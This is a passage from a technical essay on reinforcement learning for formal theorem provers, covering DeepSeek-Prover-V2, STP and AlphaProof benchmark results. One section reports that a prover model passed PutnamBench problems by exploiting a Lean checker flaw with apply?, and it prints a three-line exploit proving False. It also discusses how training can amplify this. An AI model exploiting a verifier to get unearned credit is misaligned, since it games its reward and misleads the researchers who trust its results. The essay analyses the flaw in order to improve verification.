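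The large model solved more problems with 32 reasoning attempts than with 1,024 direct ones. It probably also wrote less text in total, since its attempts on miniF2F averaged about 6,750 tokens with reasoning and 760 without. But both modes belong to the same finished model, so comparing them doesn't isolate what RL contributed.

### Proofs assembled from smaller goals

The training before RL already made it possible to prove some new theorems. DeepSeek gave hard problems to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, which planned each proof in words and then outlined it in Lean as a series of intermediate claims, with `sorry` in place of each claim's proof. A 7B prover then tried to prove the claims one at a time and could use the earlier claims as assumptions.

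If the prover proved every claim, a program joined the pieces into a full proof. Ren and colleagues kept the problems that the 7B prover had failed to solve whole but could solve in pieces. They attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to each proof, which gave them a few hundred examples of long reasoning followed by a valid proof. They also added the intermediate claims to the theorems used in expert iteration, as easier practice problems.

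DeepSeek fine-tuned the 671B model on these examples, together with direct proofs from expert iteration, and then ran GRPO. Each step used 256 theorems, chosen to be hard but solvable for the supervised model, with 32 attempts at each. The reward was 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. Early in training, an extra term penalized proofs that left out claims from the model's own plan.

The 7B model started from V1.5's base model. DeepSeek trained it to imitate the attempts that the large model made during its RL stage, along with direct proofs from expert iteration, and then trained it with RL as well.

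### Thirteen extra problems

The 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems in direct mode with 1,024 attempts per problem, more than it solved in reasoning mode and more than the 671B model solved in direct mode. This was odd because on miniF2F and ProofNet, the 7B model did better in reasoning mode, and the 671B model did better than the 7B model in the same mode.

The 671B model had not solved 13 of those 23 problems, and Ren and colleagues added these to its 49 for a total of 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they wrote that the 7B model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj` on problems about the sizes of finite sets. `Cardinal.toNat` turns the size of a set into a whole number, and `Cardinal.natCast_inj` lets a proof treat two whole numbers as equal if they are equal as sizes. The 671B model's proofs contained neither. An appendix included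 two of the 7B model's proofs as examples.

If the proofs had been valid, they would have been striking evidence of expansion, but only weak evidence that RL caused it, because both models had been through RL and they differed in size, base model and training data. Showing that RL was responsible would require comparing the 7B model with its own version from before RL.

### A theorem that Lean never recorded

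The day after the release, a Lean user who had been trying the 7B model noticed that both appendix proofs relied on `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing substantial. In the Lean Zulip discussion that followed, *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), one participant ran the first proof through a different checker, which classed it as incomplete. Another tested both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and got the same result. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had also questioned the PutnamBench proofs and pointed to possible errors in the formal statements.

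People use `apply?` while they are still writing a proof. It searches the library for results that might help and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry`, so that the user can carry on. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. Thomas Zhu, one of the participants, found that this three-line "proof" of a false statement produced no error in Lean 4.9.0:

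```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

The middle line matters because Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid logical paradoxes. `Type*` mentions a type without fixing its level, and `Cardinal.toNat` can also leave a level open. An open level would normally cause an error when Lean finished processing the theorem. But `apply?` had inserted a kind of `sorry` that Lean uses after it has reported an error, so Lean suppressed the messages that followed. It then left the theorem out of its record of proved theorems without reporting the omission.

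The kernel never accepted these proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) traces the flaw to Lean's front end, which reads the code and reports problems. DeepSeek's checker seems to have relied on those reports, counting a proof as correct when there was no message. Huajian Xin, who led the work on V1.5, told the forum that V1.5's checker looked for Lean's warning messages and that V2's should do the same.

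Forum users found that the flaw affected Lean up to version 4.12.0. Even in those versions, asking Lean which axioms the theorem `f` depends on would have exposed the flaw, because Lean reports that no such theorem exists. Rute points out that some checks that sound stricter would have missed it. Building the whole project produced no error, and a tool that rechecks every recorded proof with the kernel would have skipped this one, because Lean had not recorded it. The safest tools start from the original statement and look for a matching theorem in the submission.

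While investigating, Zhu also found a separate flaw in Lean 4.19.0. The axiom command could report that a false theorem depended on no axioms, although Lean printed an error elsewhere. A checker that used only this command would have caught the first flaw but missed the second.

### How the counts changed

The 671B model's result mostly held up when checked. Tsoukalas obtained its 49 proofs from DeepSeek and ran them through SafeVerify, a tool that compares each submission with the original statement. All 49 passed. But when he read the proofs alongside the original problems, he found mistakes in two formal statements that made the problems much easier. After he corrected the statements and sent them back to DeepSeek, the count in June 2025 was 47 of 657.

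According to Lean Zulip, DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025 and acknowledged that the 7B model had used the flaw to pass several PutnamBench problems, so the total of 62 no longer stands. If all 13 of the 7B model's extra problems were false successes, it would have solved 10 in direct mode. That score would be just below its score in reasoning mode and below the large model's, which is the usual order on other benchmarks. This is consistent with most of the 13 being false, but doesn't prove it.

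DeepSeek's miniF2F results barely changed. Of the 439 proofs it had published, only one used `apply?`, for a validation problem about numbers whose product is 1. SafeVerify rejected that proof and accepted the other 438, including all 217 for the test half. DeepSeek later removed the faulty proof from its repository and lowered the validation count by one.

V1.5 used the same kind of checker, so the flaw could have affected its results too. Xin said he had not seen `apply?` in any of V1.5's proofs. This makes it less likely that the flaw distorted the comparison of V1.5's three training stages, but a recheck would be stronger evidence. Results for V2-7B need more caution, particularly in direct mode and on old versions of Lean.

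### Why a rare false proof looks like expansion

A flaw of this kind does the most harm in exactly the tests that look for expansion. An ordinary proof technique works on some theorems and not others, but a way past the checker works on nearly anything, including theorems far too hard for the model. Suppose a model stumbles on it in one attempt out of 50,000, whatever the theorem. The expected number of PutnamBench problems with a false success is then

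$$658 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{k}\right),$$

which is about 0.4 with 32 attempts and about 13 with 1,024. Someone who read a few hundred of the model's proofs at random would probably see no false ones at all. Yet the curve would keep climbing at large budgets, as if the model had a broad reserve of rare but real proofs. Where the model can already prove most of the theorems, as on miniF2F, the same habit would barely show, because a false proof adds nothing to the count for a theorem that also has a true one.

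Training can amplify the habit because GRPO gives a large weight to a lone success in a group, even if the proof is unsound and the checker accepted it by mistake. A participant in the discussion of Rute's list therefore recommended using the strictest possible checker during training. Checking only the final results would be too late to stop the model from learning the habit.

It is still unclear whether RL taught the 7B model this trick. Expert iteration also keeps any proof the checker passes, and the 7B model used the trick in direct mode, for which it had trained on proofs from expert iteration. The faulty miniF2F proof may also date from before the RL stage. One forum user inferred from the corrected table that the 671B model had written it. But Ren and colleagues said in the original paper that they gathered the validation results during the earlier curriculum, and they credited the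 671B model's later attempts with only two more problems, both from another category.

However, the 671B model was also trained on direct proofs of this kind, and Ren and colleagues did not see the pattern of `Cardinal.toNat` with `apply?` in its PutnamBench output. RL may have made the pattern more common in the 7B model while it stayed rare in the 671B model. Counting how often the 7B model uses it before and after the RL stage would help test this.

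The habit of using `apply?` can't have become very strong in whichever model wrote the published miniF2F proofs. One forum user was surprised that the model hadn't used it more often, since doing so could have "solved" every problem in the benchmark. Another suggested that training had stopped before the model came to rely on it.

Wrong formal statements are harder to guard against, because a proof that uses one can be valid. One miniF2F test problem had a faulty translation that Kimina-Prover did not solve. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved it by deriving a contradiction, according to a participant in another discussion on Lean Zulip (2025). DeepSeek's revised paper gives a similar example from a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The Zulip participant suspected that RL had taught the model to spot such errors, but we can't tell without the supervised model's attempts at the same problems. A newer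 version of Lean would accept these proofs too, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended problem, as Tsoukalas did.

### From 47 problems to all of them

DeepSeek's record lasted a few months. In 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that Goedel-Prover-V2, a model about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's, had solved 86 problems with 184 attempts at each. They used expert iteration, RL and revision of failed proofs, so the improvement over DeepSeek's 47 can't be credited to any one of these.

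Progress then sped up, through systems that work on a single problem for hours:

| Date | System | Problems solved | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 47 of 657 | 1,024 attempts |
| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 86 | 184 attempts |
| December 2025 | Previous leaderboard best | 462 of 660 | – |
| December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 | about $54 per solved problem |
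| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 | about $68 per solved problem |
| August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | about $74 per solved problem |

The last four rows come from Logical Intelligence, the company that makes Aleph. It also says that Aleph held first place on the leaderboard on 25 August 2026. In the August run, Aleph took about six hours per proof on average, and its proofs had about 18 lemmas each. The most expensive proof cost $1,468.74. The company built up its earlier totals over several runs, with 500 problems in the first report, 137 in the next and 31 after that.

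AxiomProver, another such system, attempted new problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes it as a group of cooperating agents (programs in which a language model chooses the next action). It solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the competition on 6 December 2025 and the other four in the following days. Its proof of the first problem took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens to produce, and has 652 lines and 23 theorems.

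Every PutnamBench problem has been solved, so the strongest systems need harder tests. Lean now has a public leaderboard for difficult formalized theorems, many of them from research mathematics. A dedicated checker verifies each submitted solution. AxiomProver led the leaderboard in early September 2026 with 264 solved problems.

Not all of these systems depend on a model specially trained in Lean. Epoch AI describes ProofBench as a private set of 100 advanced problems that tests general-purpose models, which can search Lean's library and run code over as many as 40 turns per problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 is an RL-trained prover that also revises its work. The times, costs and proof lengths for Aleph and AxiomProver don't show how much RL contributed. A general-purpose model wouldn't be a clean control either, because current ones have usually had RL on mathematics and programming.

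### What an attempt means for such a system

A system that reads error messages and tries again doesn't make the independent attempts that pass@k assumes, and a single run can involve a great deal of work. AxiomProver used 7 million tokens on one problem, enough for about 1,000 of DeepSeek's reasoning attempts at their average length on miniF2F. The 671B model made roughly that many attempts at each PutnamBench problem to reach its count of 47.

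People may also adjust a system between runs. A participant on Lean Zulip (2026), discussing another agent's results on the 2025 Putnam problems, asked when its developers had chosen the settings. He argued that if they had revised the settings after studying earlier runs, the result would be closer to a collaboration between humans and AI, even if the final run needed no human help.

Keeping partial results creates a larger difficulty because it changes how the effect of RL appears. Suppose a theorem's proof needs 18 lemmas, about the average for Aleph, the plan is already known, and the model proves each lemma in 30% of its tries. The model would succeed about once in 2.6 billion attempts if it had to write the whole proof at once, but it would need about 60 tries in total if it could save each proved lemma.

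If RL raises the success rate on each lemma to 60%, the whole proof turns up about once in 10,000 attempts, and a theorem that was practically out of reach in a pass@k test becomes provable. For the system that saves its lemmas, the same improvement only halves the number of lemma attempts needed, from 60 to 30. Whether RL appears to expand what the model can prove therefore depends on whether lemmas are saved between attempts.

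A fair test would run the models from before and after RL in the same system, with the same tools, token budget and checker, and compare which theorems each one proves. None of the results above comes from such a test.

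## Training on self-made and varied problems

Reinforcement learning gets no reward from theorems that the model never proves, so on a fixed set of theorems the training signal shrinks as the model masters the rest. In *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), a model trained with the proof language Isabelle had proved 11.4% of its training statements at one point in the run. It then generated about 2.5 million attempted proofs of the remaining 79,000 statements, and only 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000.

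One remedy is to change the training problems. A model that can't prove a theorem may still prove a special case, or a lemma that the full proof needs. Training on that easier proof may make a first success on the original theorem more likely. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, from 2022, tried this with extra statements that came without proofs. When the statements varied enough in difficulty, plain expert iteration proved progressively harder ones. Newer systems generate the extra statements by machine and don't need a teacher's solutions to them, unlike Cai and colleagues' curriculum in ordinary mathematics.

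### A model that writes its own exercises

STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) uses one language model as both *conjecturer* and *prover*. The conjecturer is given a theorem the model has already proved, along with its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. For example, it started from 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and conjectured that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder but can be proved with similar techniques. The prover attempts these conjectures along with the statements from Lean Workbook that it hasn't yet proved.

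The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture, and the conjecturer trains only on those that the prover proved, using the given lemma, in one to eight attempts. Dong and Ma also discard the 20% of these whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements, because such statements tend to be complicated without being deep. They give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, to keep the conjectures from narrowing to a single topic. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures still tend to cluster around certain topics.

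In the Isabelle run, the prover found a proof for at least 47% of the conjectures, so each round gave it many proofs to learn from. It trains on accepted proofs of any statement or conjecture that it proves in fewer than half of its attempts.

### A comparison at equal numbers of generated proofs

For Lean, Dong and Ma started from the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Over 48 rounds, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. By the end it had proved 28.5% of about 89,000 Lean Workbook statements at least once. The previous best was about 13%, but it came from expert iteration with a different prover.

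Dong and Ma's controls are more informative. In *parallel sampling*, the starting model keeps making attempts without training. In plain expert iteration, the model also trains on its successes. Both make 64 attempts per round at each unproved statement. STP makes 32 and uses the other half of its budget on conjectures, so all three generate the same number of proof attempts. As that number grew, STP proved many more statements than either control.

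Unlike ordinary pass@k tests, parallel sampling gives the starting model all the attempts that training would otherwise use. Over 48 rounds, it would make 3,072 attempts at a statement that stayed unproved, while STP would make 1,536. STP therefore did better with half as many direct attempts. The comparison comes close to matching total compute, though parallel sampling uses no compute for training. Writing conjectures adds little compute, since the run produced more than 60 proofs for each conjecture.

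In the Isabelle experiment, Dong and Ma took versions of the model from different stages of an STP run and continued training each one with all three methods. STP did best each time, so its advantage doesn't depend on one starting model.

These counts include every statement that any version of the model proved during the run, so they don't show how many the final model can still prove. Many Lean Workbook statements are false as written. When Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements by hand, only 7 were provable. If that sample is typical, about 53% of the collection is provable, and STP proved roughly half of the provable statements. Because the sample is so small, the provable share could be anywhere from 39% to 69%.

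### The finished model on new theorems

STP also improved on miniF2F's test half, where its lead over the starting model lasted at large budgets. One version trained for 24 rounds on Lean Workbook alone, and the main version also trained on the validation halves of miniF2F and ProofNet. The scores are percentages:

| Attempts per theorem | V1.5, supervised | V1.5, RL | STP, Lean Workbook only | STP |
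|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| 3,200 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 61.1 | 65.0 |
| 25,600 | 55.8 | 58.4 | – | 67.6 |
| 102,400 | 57.4 | 60.2 | – | – |

STP's lead over the supervised version was 10.8 points at 128 attempts and 11.8 at 25,600. With 128 attempts, STP proved more theorems than the supervised version did with 102,400, so the attempt ratio is above 800, compared with about 4 for DeepSeek's own RL stage. Even the version that trained only on Lean Workbook has a ratio of about 670 at 128 attempts, by the same interpolation as before.

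With 25,600 attempts, STP proved about 165 theorems, while the supervised version proved 140 with four times as many attempts. STP therefore proved at least 25 theorems that the supervised version missed. This is much stronger evidence of expansion than the seven theorems that DeepSeek's RL stage appeared to add.

On ProofNet, STP scored 3.6 points higher than the supervised version at 128 attempts and 3.2 points higher, or six problems, at 25,600. DeepSeek's RL version had lost its lead over the supervised version by 25,600 attempts. STP also solved 8 problems on PutnamBench, compared with an earlier best of 6, but these are too few to add much evidence.

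Different test settings are unlikely to explain STP's lead on miniF2F. Its attempts were limited to half the length of DeepSeek's, and Lean had less time to check them. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* reports new scores for both models, with STP leading DeepSeek's supervised version by 55.9% to 46.2% with 32 attempts and 56.7% to 47.5% with 64.

The comparison between the two models isn't exact, though, because STP's training data also included human-written proofs from Mathlib. At the end of the run, Dong and Ma retrained the model from its starting version on the proofs it had collected. Leaving the proofs of conjectures out of this retraining lowered the score at 128 attempts by 2 to 3 points. Most of STP's lead must therefore come from the other proofs, but the model might not have found many of those without practising on conjectures first.

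Dong and Ma also followed DeepSeek's setup for checking proofs, which later turned out to accept some incomplete ones. Rechecking the proofs with a stricter tool would make these results more reliable.

### Imitation of accepted proofs

STP trains its model to imitate only accepted proofs. This method is usually called expert iteration, here applied to a changing set of theorems, but Dong and Ma describe it as reinforcement learning.

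The two are closely related. If a model proves a theorem with probability p, ordinary RL with a reward of 1 or 0 moves its parameters in the direction that raises p fastest, written ∇p. Suppose the model instead imitates its own accepted proofs, with a total weight of 1 for the theorem. If π(y) is the probability of proof y, the average update is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

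For a given theorem, imitation updates the model in the same direction as ordinary RL, but the update is larger when the success rate p is small. Relative to a theorem with a success rate of 1/2, one with a success rate of 1/32 gets sixteen times as much weight under imitation as under ordinary RL.

STP's updates differ from this formula in a few ways. For example, STP removes exact duplicates, so a proof the model wrote twenty times counts once. This favours rarer proofs, much as He and colleagues' unlikeliness reward does, and may help STP keep its lead at large budgets.

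Whether STP counts as RL therefore depends partly on the definition. Either way, the model wrote the new proofs itself and Lean checked them, with no stronger prover to copy during the run. STP's large gain doesn't show that imitation works better than GRPO, because STP generated 51.3 billion tokens, about 34 times as many as DeepSeek's RL stage processed. The comparison with plain expert iteration is cleaner, since both methods imitate accepted proofs and differ mainly in the theorems they attempt.

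*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a stronger prover. One copy of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proposes new theorems, and a separate copy, the solver, works on 3,323 target theorems. One version rewards the proposer when training on its conjecture would push the solver in much the same direction as training on a known proof of a related target. One of the controls trains only the solver, to test whether training the proposer helps. However, each method was run only once, and the starting model had already been trained with RL.

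### AlphaProof and 80 million translated problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), takes its varied problems from outside sources. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which has 3 billion parameters. The network takes the proof state as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. These outputs guide a tree search, in which each pass through the tree is called a *simulation*.

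After pretraining on data that contained no Lean code, AlphaProof's network was trained to imitate about 300,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib. Unlike the supervised version of V1.5, this starting network had not been trained on machine-made Lean proofs. Comparing it with the finished network therefore comes closer than the V1.5 comparison to showing what reward adds to human examples.

For the RL stage, a model based on Google's Gemini translated about a million informal problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, several for each problem. AlphaProof randomly chooses whether to prove or disprove each statement, so it can succeed even when the translation is false. The system concentrates on new problems and those with mixed results. A problem's weight falls to a tenth if it remains unsolved after eight attempts, and to a thousandth after twelve successful proofs in a row.

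AlphaProof also learns by imitation. It discards failed searches and trains the network to reproduce the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs. The standard Lean program rechecks each proof, along with the axioms it uses, before the proof counts as final.

Hubert and colleagues measure compute in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The imitation stage took about 10 TPU-days, the translation of problems about 100,000 and the RL stage about 80,000.

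### The network before and after RL

AlphaProof's scores on three held-out benchmarks rose steadily during RL. Every evaluation used 4,000 simulations per problem, so the improvement came from training. But results at a single search budget can't show whether the starting network could have proved the same theorems with more search.

A second comparison varies the search budget on problems from past IMOs. The final network solved about 30% of them with only 300 simulations. According to Hubert and colleagues, earlier versions could not reach that level "even with vastly more search". If the earlier versions' curves levelled off below 30%, RL enabled the system to solve problems it could not solve before.

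However, a tree search can level off because it explores too few openings. AlphaProof samples six tactics when it first expands a proof state. On later visits, it samples six more whenever

$$n \le 0.01 \times N^{0.6},$$

where n is the number of times it has already sampled tactics there and N is the number of visits. With 4,000 visits to the starting position, it tries at most 12 tactics. With 16,000, it tries at most 24. Suppose a proof needs an opening that an early network suggests once in a thousand tries. A longer search will hardly ever find it, but a thousand independent attempts would include it 63% of the time.

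AlphaProof can also run several independent searches, which would reduce this problem. Still, a plateau in tree search is weaker evidence of a limit than a plateau in independent attempts.

### Training on variants of the target

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can continue training during the test, which Hubert and colleagues call *test-time RL*. For each hard problem, Gemini writes variants, including simplified and generalized versions, possible lemmas and analogous problems. A program creates others by making small changes to the assumptions or the goal. Promising variants serve as models for more, until there are hundreds of thousands per problem. A copy of the trained network then trains on the variants and keeps trying the original problem until it succeeds or runs out of compute. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions at the 2024 IMO took two to three days of test-time RL.

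The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a corrected version of the miniF2F test split, a set of 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and a set of 189 held-out PutnamBench problems. Every row starts from the network as it was at the end of the main RL stage.

| Method | Compute per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
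| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Test-time RL improved on the 12-hour search by about 15 points on the IMO problems and 17 on PutnamBench. Hubert and colleagues argue that it solves problems that more search alone can't. But test-time RL used 500 TPU-days, a thousand times the 12 TPU-hours used by the search, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of more compute.

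Increasing search 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, added 10.5 points on the IMO problems and 11.5 on PutnamBench. As a rough projection, if each further tenfold increase added points at the same rate, 500 TPU-days of search would score about 56% on the IMO problems and 53% on PutnamBench. Test-time RL scored 58.3% and 56.1%, respectively. At 50 TPU-days, test-time RL would be 2 points ahead of the projection on the IMO problems and 3 points behind on PutnamBench.

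Most of the overall gain is therefore no larger than what more search might have achieved. The projection may be too generous to search, though, because the problems still unsolved are the harder ones. Results by subject, which Hubert and colleagues also published, give a more varied picture. The fourth column applies the same projection:

| Subject | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Projected search, 500 TPU-days | Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days |
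|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8 | 53.1 | 63 | 72.6 |
| IMO number theory | 38.6 | 61.3 | 88 | 75.7 |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2 | 13.5 | 16 | 20.3 |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9 | 41.2 | 58 | 61.5 |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1 | 43.0 | 46 | 64.3 |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2 | 39.5 | 54 | 66.7 |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5 | 16.7 | 17 | 38.9 |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3 | 39.5 | 81 | 35.0 |

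The analysis problems give the best evidence that test-time RL does something search doesn't. A 360-fold increase in search added less than 3 percentage points, and test-time RL then added 21, or about 12 of the 57 problems. Linear algebra shows the same pattern, but with only 18 problems. In IMO number theory, where more search was still raising the score quickly, test-time RL fell short of the projection. The projection for geometry is not credible because it rests on 20 problems and a very low first score. The analysis result is large enough to deserve a proper test with equal compute, although striking differences are easy to find by looking through eight subjects afterwards.

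Test-time RL also differs from a pass@k test in that it trains the network on the benchmark's own statements, though not on proofs of them. Hubert and colleagues ran it on many target problems at once, so practice on one problem's variants could help with another. Some of the mathematical insight may also come from Gemini, which proposes lemmas and ways to divide a problem, though the prover still has to find the proofs.

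### Including the cost of training

The compute figures in AlphaProof's results leave out the main RL stage. To match total compute, the starting model should also get the resources that went into training the other one. If training costs T and serves N problems, and the trained model spends s on each, the starting model's fair budget per problem is

$$s + \frac{T}{N}.$$

AlphaProof's main RL stage used 80,000 TPU-days. That is 179 TPU-days for each of the 447 problems in the IMO and Putnam sets, or about 400 if the translation of the training problems is included. A test with equal compute would give the starting network that much search per problem, plus the 12 TPU-hours the trained network used. The starting network's published benchmark scores used 4,000 simulations, so very long searches with it could still solve many of the same problems.

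For STP, the same calculation gives the supervised version about a million attempts at each miniF2F test theorem. The supervised version gained 1.6 points between 25,600 and 102,400 attempts. If it kept gaining at that rate, it would score about 60% with a million attempts, slightly less than STP scored with 128. STP scored 67.6% with 25,600. On these assumptions, training was the better use of compute even for a set of only 244 theorems.

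The case for training gets stronger as people use the trained model on more problems. Averaged over a million problems, AlphaProof's RL stage would use about two TPU-hours per problem. A fair compute budget for the starting model therefore depends on how many problems people use the trained model on.

### When small steps of sharpening add up

In each round, STP and AlphaProof learn only from proofs the current model can already find, so the whole process might seem to be sharpening, however many rounds it runs.

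Suppose there is a chain of eight theorems, each harder than the last. The starting model proves the first once in 30 attempts, the second once in 900, and so on, up to the eighth, which it proves about once in 656 billion. Mastering one theorem makes the model 30 times as likely to prove each later one. After the first round of training, it therefore proves the second theorem once in 30 attempts. After seven rounds, each requiring only a few dozen attempts at a theorem already within reach, it proves the eighth once in 30 attempts.

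Each round is sharpening relative to the model it started from, but the cumulative result is expansion relative to the original model, which could not have proved the eighth theorem within any budget that anyone could test. Repeated rounds also loosen the theoretical limit discussed by Wu and colleagues. If one round of ideal training multiplies the odds of success by e^β, n rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, multiply them by e^(nβ).

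The eighth proof had some tiny probability from the start, but expansion is always relative to a tested budget, so the result still counts as expansion rather than sharpening.

The argument is weak where it assumes that success on one theorem makes the next one easier. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which self-play succeeds. They link two theorems if every prover of a given type would have nearly the same success rate on both. A conjecturer follows these links from known theorems to new ones, and the prover trains on the new ones.

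Their main condition is that no finite group of theorems is too isolated. For any such group A, the links that lead out of it, written ∂A, must satisfy

$$\kappa\,|\partial A| \ge \deg(A),$$

where deg(A) is the total number of link ends at theorems in A, and κ is a fixed positive number. At least a fixed share of the link ends therefore always belongs to links that lead outside. Chen and Li prove that, under this condition and some assumptions about how well the prover learns, the number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

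The proof shows that sharpening can add up to expansion, but it doesn't show that this happens in real mathematics. Chen and Li note that the growing set could be mostly closely related theorems, such as ever more complicated arithmetic problems, so they propose a conjecturer that favours variety. Even if the set grows exponentially, the prover may never prove a particular theorem.

STP's results on Lean Workbook suggest that practice on conjectures helps with other theorems, but the effect seems to have limits. STP drew its conjectures mostly from competition-style problems and still solved only 8 of 644 problems on PutnamBench. AlphaProof had far more varied training and hundreds of thousands of variants for each hard problem, but with 500 TPU-days per problem it solved only a fifth of the IMO combinatorics set. It also solved neither combinatorics problem at the 2024 IMO.
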